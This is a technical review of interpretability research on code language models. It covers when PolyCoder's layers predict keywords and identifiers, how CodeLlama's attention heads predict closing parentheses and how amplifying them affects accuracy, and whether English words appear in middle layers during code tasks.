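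The source is a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, written for a course project in which several students applied similar methods to different code models. One of them, Kuo (2023), says in *Cross-lingual Performance of CodeGPT on the Code Completion Task* that the project lasted two months. Review by a thesis committee is less rigorous than peer review, and Mekkes calls the gap significant without reporting a statistical test. Most of the results are box plots with no printed values, but the sample is large, and the code and data are public. The finding that language-defined tokens come earlier deserves some confidence, more than the exact figure of two layers does.

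### Design and labels

The test files came from The Stack, a public collection of permissively licensed source code, and covered Java, C++, Python, Go, Kotlin and Julia. PolyCoder's training data included neither Kotlin nor Julia. Mekkes removed comments and docstrings and gave the model 1,024 tokens of preceding code for each prediction, the length it was trained on. Each language had 200 file sections with 1,000 predictions each, or about 200,000 predictions in total. Unlike in the inputs of Haider and colleagues, the context length does not depend on the position in the line.

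Mekkes excluded white space and labelled each remaining token to be predicted as either language-defined or user-defined. The language-defined group consists of keywords (`for`, `return`), operators (`+`, `&&`) and punctuation (`(`, `}`), identified using each language's official documentation. All other tokens counted as user-defined.

| Language | Language-defined tokens | Keywords among them | User-defined tokens |
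| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Java | 42,357 | 9,317 (22%) | 62,171 |
| C++ | 42,263 | 6,985 (17%) | 82,026 |
| Python | 32,039 | 5,646 (18%) | 81,003 |
| Go | 57,001 | 6,579 (12%) | 96,392 |
| Julia | 43,369 | 4,762 (11%) | 91,094 |
| Kotlin | 32,953 | 4,468 (14%) | 56,212 |

Most language-defined tokens are therefore operators and punctuation, such as equals signs and brackets, so the main comparison reflects these more than keywords. Mekkes recognised this skew and plotted keywords separately, but reports only that their depths varied more.

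The user-defined group is also mixed. It includes library names such as `print`, which Mekkes acknowledges could have gone in either group, and, by the same rule, most numbers and the contents of strings. It also includes the later pieces of names that the tokeniser has split, which are often easy to predict. Kuo lists `estamp`, presumably from `timestamp`, among the tokens that another model, CodeGPT, most often got right from its first layer. A comparison using only the first piece of each name would probably show a wider gap.

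### Layers 6 and 8

The two typical layers are at relative depths of 0.25 and 0.33. The gap of about two layers appeared in all six languages, including the two that PolyCoder was not trained on. Mekkes also plotted eight common tokens individually, four language-defined (`return`, `else`, `if` and `=`) and four user-defined (`key`, `value`, `start` and `message`). They followed the same pattern as the groups, with `=` especially early.

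These layers are much lower than the ones at which agreement rose steeply in the larger PolyCoder. The two results don't contradict each other, because nearly everything about the measurement differs. Mekkes decoded the whole residual stream instead of feed-forward outputs alone, supplied a long context instead of single lines, and compared each layer's prediction with the token in the file instead of the model's final output.

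Correct predictions appear early in PolyCoder, even for a tuned lens. In the general-purpose model in *Darkness Visible*, a tuned lens halfway through the layers was right on fewer than half as many tokens as at the final layer. In PolyCoder, the lens was already right on a typical identifier a third of the way through. Part of the difference could be because code is often more predictable than ordinary prose, but some of it probably comes from how the thesis counts tokens.

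### The "first correct layer" rule

Mekkes counts a layer as a token's first correct layer only if no lower layer is correct and no higher layer is incorrect. Taken literally, this definition excludes from the statistics any token that is right, then wrong, then right again as the layers go up.

Here are four invented tokens in a six-layer model, with R for right and W for wrong:

| Next token in the file | Layers 1 to 6 | First match | Settling | Literal rule |
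| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `=` | W R R R R R | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `else` | W W W R R R | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| `start` | W R W W R R | 2 | 5 | dropped |
| `message` | W W R R R W | 3 | none | dropped |
| Average | | 2.75 | 3.67 | 3.00 |

For `start`, layer 2 fails because layers 3 and 4 are wrong, and layer 5 fails because layer 2 was already right.

Mekkes probably did not intend this. The thesis presents the rule as a way to handle cases where the model changes its prediction before settling, which suggests keeping those cases. On the project's poster, Mekkes defines the depth as the first layer that is correct "without it changing in later layers". This is a settling layer, which would give `start` a depth of 5. The thesis and the poster describe different rules, and only the published code can show which one produced the plots.

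If the literal rule excluded tokens whose predictions go from right to wrong and back, the averages are probably too low, because these tokens can't settle before layer 3 and many will settle much later. The effect on the gap between identifiers and punctuation depends on which switch more often. If identifiers do, the rule removes more late-settling identifiers and makes the gap look smaller than it is.

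Such reversals do seem to happen in code models. Keeler's *A Cross-Lingual Evaluation of CodeGen's Performance in Code Completion* (2023), from the same student project, applied a tuned lens to a 20-layer CodeGen model and found that accuracy fell at layers 7, 12 and 20, so some predictions went from right to wrong at those layers. Keeler's averages ranged from 5.5 to 6.1 depending on the language, but they use the plain first match and can't be compared directly with Mekkes's figures.

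Later work defines these measures more clearly. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) uses the settling layer and takes the model's own final token as the target, so every position has a value. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) separately reports the first layer where the correct token ranks top and the layer from which it stays top.

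### Tokens that end up wrong

Under either version of the rule, a token counts only if the final prediction is correct. Mekkes excludes failed predictions because nobody can tell how many more layers they would have needed. That is reasonable, but the depths therefore describe only the tokens PolyCoder predicted correctly, which are likely to be the easier ones.

The average layer counts only correct predictions, which matters most for Kotlin and Julia, where Mekkes found more failed predictions. As an invented example, suppose that in Java the model correctly predicts 40 punctuation marks at layer 5 and 40 names at layer 9, for an average of 7. In Kotlin, every token takes one layer longer, but the model gets only 10 of the names right. The Kotlin average is then (40 × 6 + 10 × 10) / 50 = 6.8, which is lower than Java's. A low average in an unfamiliar language can therefore mean that the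 model failed on the hard tokens. Mekkes is also cautious and does not conclude that the model's ability transfers between languages.

Two of the related theses found that exposure to a language in training did matter. Kuo studied a 12-layer version of CodeGPT and reported a score described as the reciprocal of the average depth of correct predictions. Converted to layers, the averages are 5.9 for Java, 6.8 for Python and 8.1 for Go, which were all in the fine-tuning data, and 8.5 to 8.9 for C++, Kotlin and Julia, which were not. *A Study on the Impact of Common Code Structures* (Popescu, 2023) found that in the 12-layer model CodeParrot, common tokens became correct at an average layer of 3.53 in Java but about 6 in Julia. CodeParrot's training data held 108 GB of Java and 0.3 GB of Julia.

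Kuo also found that 50–60% of wrong predictions appeared only at the last layer, while correct predictions mostly appeared between layers 6 and 8. A measure that counts only correct tokens misses these last-layer errors. CodeGPT was wrong on about 31% of Java tokens and 42% of Kotlin tokens, so they make up roughly 15–18% of all Java predictions and 21–25% of all Kotlin predictions.

The effect of this selection on the gap between language-defined and user-defined tokens is less clear. If the model fails mostly on difficult identifiers, the true gap is wider than two layers. But *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation* (2026) found that models mispredict keywords more often than expected, so the filter may remove difficult keywords too.

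The result for `=` has a related problem. If a low layer predicted `=` after every variable name, and `=` came next in 30 cases out of 100, those 30 would count as early successes for `=`. The 70 wrong predictions would not appear in its statistics, because those positions are counted under the token that actually came next. An early depth for `=` may therefore mean only that `=` is a good default guess. The lens may not be the source of this default. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tested whether the tuned lens biases early predictions towards frequent tokens, and concluded that these predictions reflect information in the early layers.

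### Fixed meaning or frequency

Mekkes expected language-defined tokens to emerge in earlier layers because their structure and meaning are fixed. These tokens are also very common, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The four individual identifiers are some evidence against frequency alone, since `key` and `value` are common too, but both are surely much rarer than `=`.

Popescu grouped tokens by how common they are, using a hand-picked list for each language and leaving out white space and standalone brackets. In Java, the common tokens became correct 2.7 layers earlier than the rest (3.53 against 6.27), a larger gap than Mekkes found, in a model half as deep. In C++, the gap was only about one layer. Kuo's lists also support frequency as the explanation. In Python, the tokens that CodeGPT most often got right from the first layer include `self`, which is an ordinary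 identifier under Python's rules but appears in almost every class.

A token with a fixed meaning can still be hard to predict. In Java, C++, Go and Kotlin, `}` tops Kuo's list of tokens that CodeGPT got wrong with the same early confidence, and in Julia `end` does. Kuo points out that the preceding code often doesn't determine these tokens. For example, the programmer may choose to write another statement before `}`.

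Popescu found that ` return` and ` if`, each with a leading space, were correct from layer 1 in Julia, and attributed this to consistent indentation. However, no test compared well-indented with badly indented code. Frequency may also explain this result, and more simply, since a word often follows a run of spaces at the start of a line and these two are among the most likely. The surrounding construction matters too. Tokens inside Python's `print` statements became correct at about layer 5, while those in C++ print statements did so between layers 6 and 7 on average. Popescu suggests this is partly because C++ prints with `<<`, which is also a bitwise operator.

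A direct test would compare a rare keyword, such as Java's `volatile`, with an identifier that is equally common in the training data. If the prediction of the keyword still settled at an earlier layer, frequency alone could not explain the difference.

Newer studies also sort code tokens by kind, but they do not measure when predictions settle. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) trained probes to predict syntax-tree nodes and found them most accurate in the earliest layers. This fits with early settling of punctuation, although information about syntax is not the same as a prediction of the next token. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) studied a model that sends each token through a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and compared the experts chosen at matching positions in pairs of generated programs. When both programs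 had the same token there, the overlap was highest for keywords (0.685, from only 23 positions) and lowest for numbers (0.522).

### Idle attention heads

Mekkes examined PolyCoder's attention heads, the 16 parallel units in each attention sub-layer, to try to explain the gap. Earlier work on general language models had found that a head with nothing relevant to attend to often attends to the first token of the text. Mekkes treated such heads as idle and counted them in 60 predictions of `else` and 60 of `start`, in both Java and Go. The early layers had almost no idle heads for either word. In later layers, the share of idle heads was about 7 percentage points higher for `start` than for `else`, which made it two to three times as high.

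The definition of "idle" is weak. With 1,024 tokens of context, no head in the sample put more than 15% of its attention on the first token, so Mekkes classed the top 5% of heads on this measure as idle, even though they directed at least 85% of their attention elsewhere. The measure also adds up attention from all 1,024 positions, although PolyCoder predicts `start` only at the last one. The difference could therefore come from the kind of file in which each word appears.

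One word from each group is also too few to represent all keywords and identifiers. Popescu examined 18,000 heads and found similar shares of idle ones for common and uncommon tokens, and Kuo found little difference between token categories. The timing is also a problem, because the extra idle heads appear in later layers, after the prediction of a typical identifier has already become correct. Mekkes accepts that the idle heads are only part of the explanation and infers that the early heads must be better at resolving language-defined tokens, but the experiment did not test this.

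## Closing parentheses in CodeLlama

In PolyCoder, predictions of Mekkes's language-defined tokens, mostly operators and punctuation, typically became correct a quarter of the way through the layers. Closing parentheses belong to that group, but predicting them can require counting. For example, `print(str(str(12` needs `)))` to close its three open parentheses. Samuel Miller, Daking Rai and Ziyu Yao studied this case in CodeLlama-7B in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, and found that the right token usually ranked first only in about the last fifth of the layers. They then broke the prediction down into the contributions of individual components and found that some favoured a wrong token.

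CodeLlama-7B has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. Meta made it by training its general model, Llama 2, further on code. Miller and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 31, so their layer 25 is the twenty-sixth, at a relative depth of 0.81.

### The prompts

Each of the 168 prompts consists of a comment and an unfinished line of Python:

```
#print a string 12
print(str(str(12
```

The comment specifies the number to print, because without it another digit would be as good a continuation as a closing parenthesis. The lines nest calls to `str`, `list` or `set` inside `print`, with between 2 and 12 open parentheses. CodeLlama's tokeniser merges closing parentheses, so the answer is always a single token of two, three or four parentheses. When a line has more than four open parentheses, the prompt includes some of the closing ones and the model has to supply the rest.

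| Correct next token | Prompts | Accuracy | Wrong token used for comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `))` | 56 | 100% | `)` |
| `)))` | 84 | 76.2% | `))` |
| `))))` | 28 | 100% | `)))` |

CodeLlama is less accurate on three parentheses than on four, but all 20 errors came from lines with nine to eleven open parentheses, and no line in the four-parenthesis group has more than eight. The errors therefore suggest that the model has trouble with deep nesting, and the accuracies can't show which of the three tokens is hardest to predict.

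### When the right token appears

Miller and colleagues applied the logit lens to the residual stream after every layer. For `))`, the correct token entered the top ten at a median layer of 18. The median first-match layer and the median settling layer were both 25. For `)))` and `))))`, the correct token ranked first only in the final layers.

The target here is the correct token rather than the model's own output. This makes no difference in the two- and four-parenthesis groups, because the model got every prompt right. In the three-parenthesis group, 20 of the 84 prompts have no settling layer because the model got them wrong. Miller and colleagues describe the median as covering all prompts but do not explain how they handled these. If the failures counted as "never", the median would fall about two-thirds of the way through the successful prompts, ranked from earliest to latest, instead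 of in the middle, and would look later than it should. This can't be the main reason for the late emergence, though, since `))))` is equally late without any failures.

Miller and colleagues conjecture that two parentheses are easier for CodeLlama than three or four. Another possibility, similar to the problem with `=` in PolyCoder, is that CodeLlama's upper layers favour `))` after any nested call. Since every prompt in a group has the same answer, `))` would then appear early in its own group without any counting. The correct answers in the other groups would appear late because later layers had to replace that default. One could check this from which token ranks first at layer 25 when the correct answer is `))))`. The study doesn't report this, but one of its findings about individual attention heads makes such a default plausible.

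### From layers to components

To find which parts of the model produce the correct token $t$, Miller and colleagues used the logit difference between $t$ and a wrong token $c$ with one fewer parenthesis. A component that raises the logits of all parenthesis tokens equally doesn't change this difference, so the metric isolates components that help choose between them.

Leaving aside the final normalisation, which the paper's formula also omits, the logit difference after the last layer is

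$$D = (w_t - w_c)\cdot h_L,$$

where $w_t$ and $w_c$ are the vectors in the unembedding matrix for the two tokens. Since $h_L$ is a sum, $D$ is one too. Each attention sub-layer is itself the sum of its heads' outputs $a_{\ell,j}$, so with $m_\ell$ for the output of a feed-forward sub-layer,

$$D = (w_t - w_c)\cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell}\Big[\sum_j (w_t - w_c)\cdot a_{\ell,j} + (w_t - w_c)\cdot m_\ell\Big].$$

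CodeLlama-7B has 32 heads in each layer, so the sum has 1,057 terms, including the initial token vector. Positive terms favour the correct token and negative terms favour the wrong one. Miller and colleagues examined the sum by layer, then by sub-layer, then by head.

| Correct token | Layers that add most to $D$ | Attention sub-layers that add most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `))` | 27, 30 | 30, 27 |
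| `)))` | 30, 31 | 30, 31 |
| `))))` | 31, 26 | 31, 30 |

In every group, the five largest positive contributors include both kinds of sub-layer, with attention contributing at least as much as the feed-forward sub-layers. The most prominent negative contributions for `))` and `)))` come from feed-forward sub-layers. In the `str` prompts that need two parentheses, feed-forward sub-layers favour `))` most strongly at layers 27 and 22, and favour `)` at layers 28 and 30. Layer 30 contains one of the largest contributions in each direction. If, for illustration, its attention added 3.0 to the logit difference and its feed-forward sub-layer subtracted 2.0, a measurement taken only after the whole layer would show a rise of 1.0 and hide the two opposing contributions.

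Surprisingly, the logit lens readings show that in a typical two-parenthesis prompt, `))` already ranks first at layer 25, before the two layers that add most to its lead. Most of the evidence for `))` over `)` therefore seems to arrive after the prediction has settled. The later contributions could still be necessary, because without them the negative updates at layers 28 and 30 might put `)` back on top. For three and four parentheses, by contrast, the largest contributions come at about the same depth as the change of rank.

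The logit difference also behaves differently from the rank in earlier layers. For the `list` and `set` prompts in the two-parenthesis group, the logit of `))` overtakes that of `)` at around layer 18, which is also the median layer at which `))` enters the top ten. It ranks first seven layers later, so tokens other than `)` are presumably still ahead of it in between. The `str` prompts with six open parentheses behave similarly. Miller and colleagues suggest that middle-to-late layers have a larger role in harder prompts, though this is based on a few types of prompt.

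### Two heads with the same attention pattern

The two heads that contribute most to `))` are head 0 in layer 30 (L30H0) and head 24 in layer 27 (L27H24). In the other two groups, L30H0 also promotes the correct token, but L27H24 suppresses it.

A head's output depends on its attention pattern, which sets how much information it takes from each earlier position, and on learned weights that turn that information into an update. L30H0 and L27H24 have very similar attention patterns. Both take most of their information from the innermost call that is still open, which in `print(str(str(12` is the second `str`. Miller and colleagues conclude that both heads track how many parentheses the line has already closed, but that only L30H0 converts this into the correct number still missing. L27H24 promotes `))` regardless of how many the line needs, which they call an "incorrect knowledge association".

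The attention patterns support part of this account. Attending to the innermost open call identifies which call has to close next, but not how many parentheses that takes, which depends on the nesting depth. An earlier layer may have stored the depth in the vector at that position, and L30H0 may copy it from there. If so, earlier components do the counting without writing anything the unembedding can decode as a parenthesis, and L30H0 turns the count into a token.

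Describing L27H24 as a head that promotes `))` also doesn't fully explain the results. In the three-parenthesis group, the comparison token is `))`, so a head that promotes `))` lowers the logit difference by definition. But in the four-parenthesis group, the logit difference is between `))))` and `)))`. A head that raised only `))` would leave that difference unchanged, yet L27H24 lowers it. The head must therefore also raise the logit of `)))` relative to `))))`, perhaps because it promotes shorter runs of parentheses in general.

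"Harm" here means a smaller lead for the correct token, which does not necessarily cause an error. CodeLlama got all 28 four-parenthesis prompts right despite the harm from L27H24. No one tested whether this head caused the 20 errors in the three-parenthesis group.

The study's evidence consists of direct contributions and attention patterns on 168 prompts, all made from one template around `print`. The study includes no ablations, which are experiments that remove a component and run the rest of the model without it. Direct contributions can be calculated exactly, but they do not predict what would happen if L27H24 were removed, because layers 28 to 31 would then receive a different input and might compensate. Miller and colleagues propose suppressing such heads as future work.

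### Sound and faulty components

Their next study took a different approach and amplified the good heads instead. Rai, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, tested seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, of which only CodeLlama is a code language model. They added prompts that need a single parenthesis. Before any intervention, the models had these accuracies:

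| Model | `)` | `))` | `)))` | `))))` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |

For CodeLlama, four closing parentheses are now harder than three, the reverse of the first study's result. The new example prompts, such as `print(str(str(454`, contain no closing parentheses, so deeper nesting always requires a longer token. This removes the very deeply nested lines behind the earlier errors, and the new order fits better with the late emergence of `))))`.

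Rai and colleagues scored each attention head, and each neuron in the feed-forward sub-layers, as if it made its own prediction. Their results confirm the importance of L30H0, the only head in any of the seven models that is accurate for all four tokens. In Llama 2, the same head is listed as accurate only for two and three parentheses. Further training on code may therefore have extended a head that could already do part of the task, although this evidence comes from only one pair of models.

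Rai and colleagues list L27H24 as accurate for both `)` and `))`, so it can't be promoting two parentheses in every context, and the earlier account of the head needs revising. The first study couldn't have found this because it had no single-parenthesis prompts. L27H24 now appears to work for shallow nesting but fail for deeper nesting.

The follow-up also attributes the prediction to many more components. It lists 34 of CodeLlama's heads as accurate for at least one token, 26 for `)` but only six for `))))`. These lists probably overstate how many heads count parentheses, because all the prompts for one token have the same answer. A head that always promoted `))))` would be perfectly accurate on the four-parenthesis prompts. Accuracy on several tokens is better evidence of counting, and only seven of the 34 heads have it.

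Precision and recall help separate the two cases. A component's recall for a token is the share of prompts needing that token on which the component promotes it. Its precision is the share of its promotions of that token that are correct. If a head promoted `))` on every prompt, and the four answers were equally common, its recall for `))` would be 100% and its precision 25%. Rai and colleagues found that most components scored low on both. A few had high recall, but none had high precision. They call this "noisy promotion", meaning that even the useful components tend to promote wrong tokens along with the right one, and the output depends on the sum of all these contributions.

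On this account, a model makes an error when its unreliable components, which Rai and colleagues call faulty mechanisms, outweigh the reliable ones, the sound mechanisms. The lists of heads lend some support to this, since having heads that promote the right token is evidently not enough. GPT-2 XL has 16 heads that are accurate for `))))` but never outputs that token when it should, while Pythia has two such heads and is right 83% of the time.

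### Amplifying the reliable heads

To test the account, Rai and colleagues developed RASteer, which ranks components by F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and multiplies the outputs of the top-ranked ones by a constant between 1.1 and 2.0 before adding them to the residual stream. They chose the constant for each model using separate development examples. RASteer amplified the same heads for every prompt and at every position, so it used no information about how many parentheses a line needed.

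Amplifying the ten best heads in GPT-2 XL raised it from 0% to about 100% on both three and four parentheses, and five heads were enough for three parentheses. Five heads also raised CodeLlama from 87% to about 100% on four parentheses. With 60 heads, every model reached about 100% on every token, except GPT-2 Small on `))))`. Amplifying feed-forward neurons did little, especially in the smaller models. In GPT-2 XL, 60 neurons had no effect on three parentheses. These results agree with the larger role of attention in the first study, and they are stronger evidence because the experiment changed the model's output instead of only decomposing it.

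The experiment shows that a few heads can determine the answer, but it doesn't show that faulty heads cause the errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the reliable heads add 2.0 to the logit difference and everything else subtracts 3.5. The difference is then -1.5, and the model answers incorrectly. Doubling the reliable heads' contribution raises the difference to 0.5 and corrects the answer, if the later layers' contributions stay the same. The doubling would work equally well whether the 3.5 came from a few misleading heads, a general preference for common tokens, or the feed-forward sub-layers. Telling these apart would require removing the suspected heads, including L27H24, and checking whether the errors disappear, which RASteer does not do.

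The account also does not explain why amplification corrected GPT-2 Medium but not GPT-2 Small. Each model has one head that is accurate for `))))`, and the F1 scores of their best 60 heads have similar distributions. Rai and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to a factor they have not identified.

They compared RASteer with activation patching, a causal method that runs the model on one prompt but replaces a single head's output with its output from a prompt that needs a different number of parentheses. If the probability of the right token falls, the head matters for that prediction, either directly or through later layers. In CodeLlama, with all feed-forward sub-layers left intact, five heads at particular positions accounted for at least 90% of the effect on the logit of `)))`. Reaching the same share for `))))` took 152, so that prediction seems to depend on many more parts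 of the model. The number does not simply grow with the length of the token, since `)` took 31.

Amplifying the five heads that patching ranked highest in CodeLlama also raised its accuracy to about 100%. Three of them were also in RASteer's top five, and amplifying only those three was enough. In Pythia, the two methods shared only one useful head. Amplifying it had no effect, but amplifying the other four heads from either method raised accuracy to about 100%. Evidently, several groups of heads in the same model can produce the right answer, so removing any one group might change little.

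Another experiment on GPT-2 Medium shows that direct attribution can miss important heads. With RASteer's top ten heads amplified, accuracy on four parentheses was about 100%. Rai and colleagues then also amplified five heads that patching had identified at earlier positions in the line, where a head can't write directly into the final prediction. Accuracy fell to 4%, and with ten such heads it was close to zero. These heads have no term of their own in the sum for $D$, but later components depend heavily on what they write.

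Amplification had little effect on CodeLlama's performance on other coding tasks. With 20 heads amplified, its HumanEval score fell from 30.48% to 29.87%, or one problem out of 164. Pythia gained one problem, and Llama 2 rose from 11.58% to 17.07%. Amplifying up to 60 heads lowered the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia by 1 to 1.5 percentage points. Rai and colleagues warn that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate the benefit, and that treating the logits as a simple sum may overlook components that suppress noise. The negative feed-forward contributions at layers 28 and 30 in the first study could be suppressing noise, or they could be faulty.

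## English words and other programming languages in the middle layers

Miller and colleagues tracked only the parenthesis tokens through CodeLlama, so they did not record which tokens rank first before the correct one does. Two other studies did, using the logit lens. Both found that English words and programming keywords rank above the correct code token in the middle layers, and that the correct token overtakes them only near the top. Some researchers describe this as models "thinking in English", but much of the evidence has simpler explanations.

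### Translation between programming languages

Kargaran and colleagues applied the logit lens to CodeLlama-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, while both translated code. They used 581 snippets, each available in C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python, which gives 42 translation directions. Each prompt showed four translated examples, such as Java's `public int value = 5;` next to Python's `value = 5`, and then a fifth snippet to translate. After each prediction, they inserted the correct token so that an early mistake could not affect later positions. They did not use the tuned lens because it might hide the intermediate words they were looking for.

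The ten most probable tokens at every layer were looked up in a list of English words and in lists of keywords and built-in names for 22 programming languages. Neither group had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. From about layer 15 of 32, English words, programming keywords and the correct next token all rose sharply in probability, with the first two groups initially ahead of the correct token. Those two groups later declined, while the correct token kept rising until the last layer. Its rise was gradual in CodeLlama, but in Llama 3.1 it rose slowly and then jumped in the top three layers.

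Among the individual languages, keywords of the output language were the most prominent, followed by those of popular languages such as C++ and C#. The input language had less influence. Some of the output language's lead is just the correct next token becoming readable, because whenever that token is a keyword, it belongs to the output language by definition. The lead therefore does not by itself show that the model has already chosen the output language when keywords become readable.

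Kargaran and colleagues also recorded the rank $r$ of the highest-ranked word in each group and averaged $1/r$. A group that always came first would score 1, and one that always came fourth would score 0.25. In Llama 3.1, English words that are also programming keywords reached 0.7 at layer 23. At the last layer, where the correct token ranks first, programming keywords still scored 0.4, and so did English words that are not keywords. Ordinary words evidently often rank just below the top token, even when the model's final prediction is a code token. Their high rank in a middle layer is therefore weak evidence for a separate English stage.

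The comparison also favours large groups. A dictionary has far more entries than any keyword list, so one of its words is more likely to rank high by chance. The correct token is least likely to benefit from this because it is a single entry. C++ and C# have some of the largest keyword lists, which may fully explain why they come right after the output language. Random word lists of the same sizes would have shown how much of each score to expect by chance.

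### One position in a Rust loop

Kargaran and colleagues illustrate the method with CodeLlama translating a `for` loop from Java to Rust, a language outside the seven they measured. Rust uses two dots for a range of numbers, as in `for i in 0..10`. Where `..` comes next, the lens output included `until` and `through`, in earlier layers or with lower probabilities. Other words in the model's intermediate layers during this translation include `range`, `interval` and `ten`, the last presumably where the model had to write `10`.

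`until` is a keyword in Ruby, so a lookup counts it as both a programming keyword and an English word. Ruby's `until` is followed by a condition and would not normally come between two numbers, but the English word fits well there, as in "from 0 until 10". `through` also sounds natural there but is slightly wrong, because Rust's `0..10` stops at 9.

That inexact match points to a limitation of the lens, which can only return tokens from the vocabulary. Suppose the vector at this position represents something like "a range, with the upper limit still to come". No token means exactly that, so the unembedding returns the tokens whose directions are closest, and `until` is a reasonable candidate. The lens would give the same output if the model had formed the English word, so the output can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

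### English words for Python code

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, looked for similar words in Python. Their hypothesis is that a model gives inputs with the same meaning similar vectors, whatever the language or medium, and that words from its main training language can label this shared space. The code experiments used Llama 2, CodeLlama's parent model, and 974 short programs from the MBPP collection. The first two rows below are from their paper, and the third is the Rust position:

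| Code so far | Token in the middle layers | How the code continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `[1.0, 2.0,` | `and` | `3.0` |
| `for idx2, e2 in enumerate(numbers` | `except` | `): if idx != idx2:` |
| `for i in 0` | `until`, `through` | `..` |

Wu and colleagues interpret the second row as the start of an English paraphrase, "for each element in numbers, except if it is equal to `idx`". Python's `except` keyword, which handles errors, would be a syntax error at this point, and `!=`, the code that expresses the exception, is still several tokens away. This is a single chosen example, but if their interpretation is right, the lens shows part of a plan for the next line of code and not only an early prediction of the next token.

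They tested the list pattern on all 6,923 commas inside lists. In the middle layers, `and` was more probable than the actual next token, but in the final layers it was less probable. `and` was also more probable than `or` and `not`, which are Python keywords too, so being a keyword doesn't explain the result. A simpler explanation is that "and" very often follows a comma in English text, which Llama 2 could have learned without representing anything about lists. Running the same test on commas that don't continue a list would have helped distinguish these explanations.

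The results of the second test are harder to explain by such habits. A function's definition names its arguments, but a call usually passes other expressions. In `range(n)`, for example, `n` plays the role of `end`. Across 540 arguments, the vector just before the argument was closer to the role name (such as `end`) in the early and middle layers, and closer to the actual expression only in the final ones. Since the role changes with the function, a fixed association with `(` or `,` can't produce the right names.

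The result still has two weaknesses. First, role names may be closer simply because they are more common than expressions such as `n`. Wu and colleagues report no correction for this in the code experiment, though they did correct for it in a test on English sentences. In that test, the word `agent` almost always had the highest probability whatever the actual role, and the right role ranked first only after they subtracted each word's average. Second, role names also appear in code and its documentation, so a model that represents `end` before writing `n` may be using a word it learned from function definitions, in which case "English" would be a misleading label.

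### Changing `range(n)` to `range(0, n)`

Wu and colleagues then changed the vector and checked whether the output changed with it. Python accepts both `range(end)` and `range(start, end)`, so they took the 159 single-argument calls in MBPP and tried to make Llama 2 write the two-argument form. At layer 17, at the position of the opening parenthesis, they added

$$\Delta h = \alpha\,(w_{\text{start}} - w_{\text{end}}),$$

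where $w_{\text{start}}$ and $w_{\text{end}}$ are the unembedding vectors of the two words and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With a stronger push, more of the calls became `range(0, end)`, up to 67% of them, or about 107 calls.

This is stronger evidence than the readings. The vector came from the word `start`, yet the model wrote `0`, the appropriate value for a start, so some layer above 17 must have turned one into the other. Wu and colleagues think the difference between `start` and `end` is unlikely to resemble that between `0` and the expression actually used as the end, so the vector probably did not promote `0` directly.

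`range(0, n)` is an obvious second choice after `range(n)`, so any disturbance that weakened the first choice might sometimes have produced it. Adding a vector of the same size made from unrelated words would test this. The experiment also shows that the upper layers respond to this direction when someone adds it, which doesn't quite show that they rely on it in normal use. However, the effect appeared at the strength and position that the hypothesis predicted, and I expect an unrelated vector to be less effective.

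### Whether the models think in English

The idea of an English stage comes from research on natural languages. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) prompted Llama 2 to translate words, such as French "fleur" into Chinese, and found English words in the intermediate layers. The paper attributes them to an English bias in the model's space of concepts, rather than to the model translating first into English and then into the target language.

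Later work supports the weaker reading. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) found that the English words in Llama 3's intermediate layers already follow the word order of the target language. If the model first composed an English phrase, the words would presumably be in English order.

The language of the intermediate words also depends on the training data. When Wu and colleagues gave English text to Baichuan-2, a mainly Chinese model, its intermediate layers were closer to Chinese. BLOOM, whose training languages are more balanced, had no clear intermediate language, and its top tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. Its vectors for a sentence and its translation were still more similar than those for unrelated sentences. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found mostly Japanese tokens in one model that reasons in Japanese, but many Chinese tokens in two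 others, Qwen-3 and Swallow.

A shared representation doesn't need to be in English or any other readable language. English words probably appear in Llama models because English dominates their training text and the unembedding has many English directions close to the shared ones. Code is harder to interpret because `and`, `except`, `start`, `end` and `range` are both ordinary English words and words programmers use in code. Keywords that aren't English words, such as Python's `elif`, would be more informative. If earlier layers returned "otherwise" before the model predicted `elif`, that would be evidence for English, while `else` would fit English and another programming language equally well.

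### Layers that programming languages share

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* measured shared representation without decoding any words, by comparing the vectors of functions that solve the same problem in different programming languages. Similarity was at or near its highest in layers 8 to 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and layers 31 to 43 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a code language model. Probes for syntax-tree nodes were least accurate within the same ranges, at about layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and recovered in the upper layers. The paper calls these ranges "concept layers", where the model represents what the code does more than how it is written in a particular language.

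High similarity alone could be misleading, because a model's vectors may all point in roughly the same direction. The paper's test on code clones, programs that do the same thing in different ways, is more convincing because it requires separating matching pairs from the rest. Using vectors from layer 9 of Llama 3.1 gave an F1 score of 0.823, compared with 0.684 from asking the model directly.

In the same Llama model, Kargaran and colleagues found almost no probability on English words or keywords before layer 15. The shared representation therefore seems to form mostly before the lens can decode words from it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model reaches the shared meaning through English.

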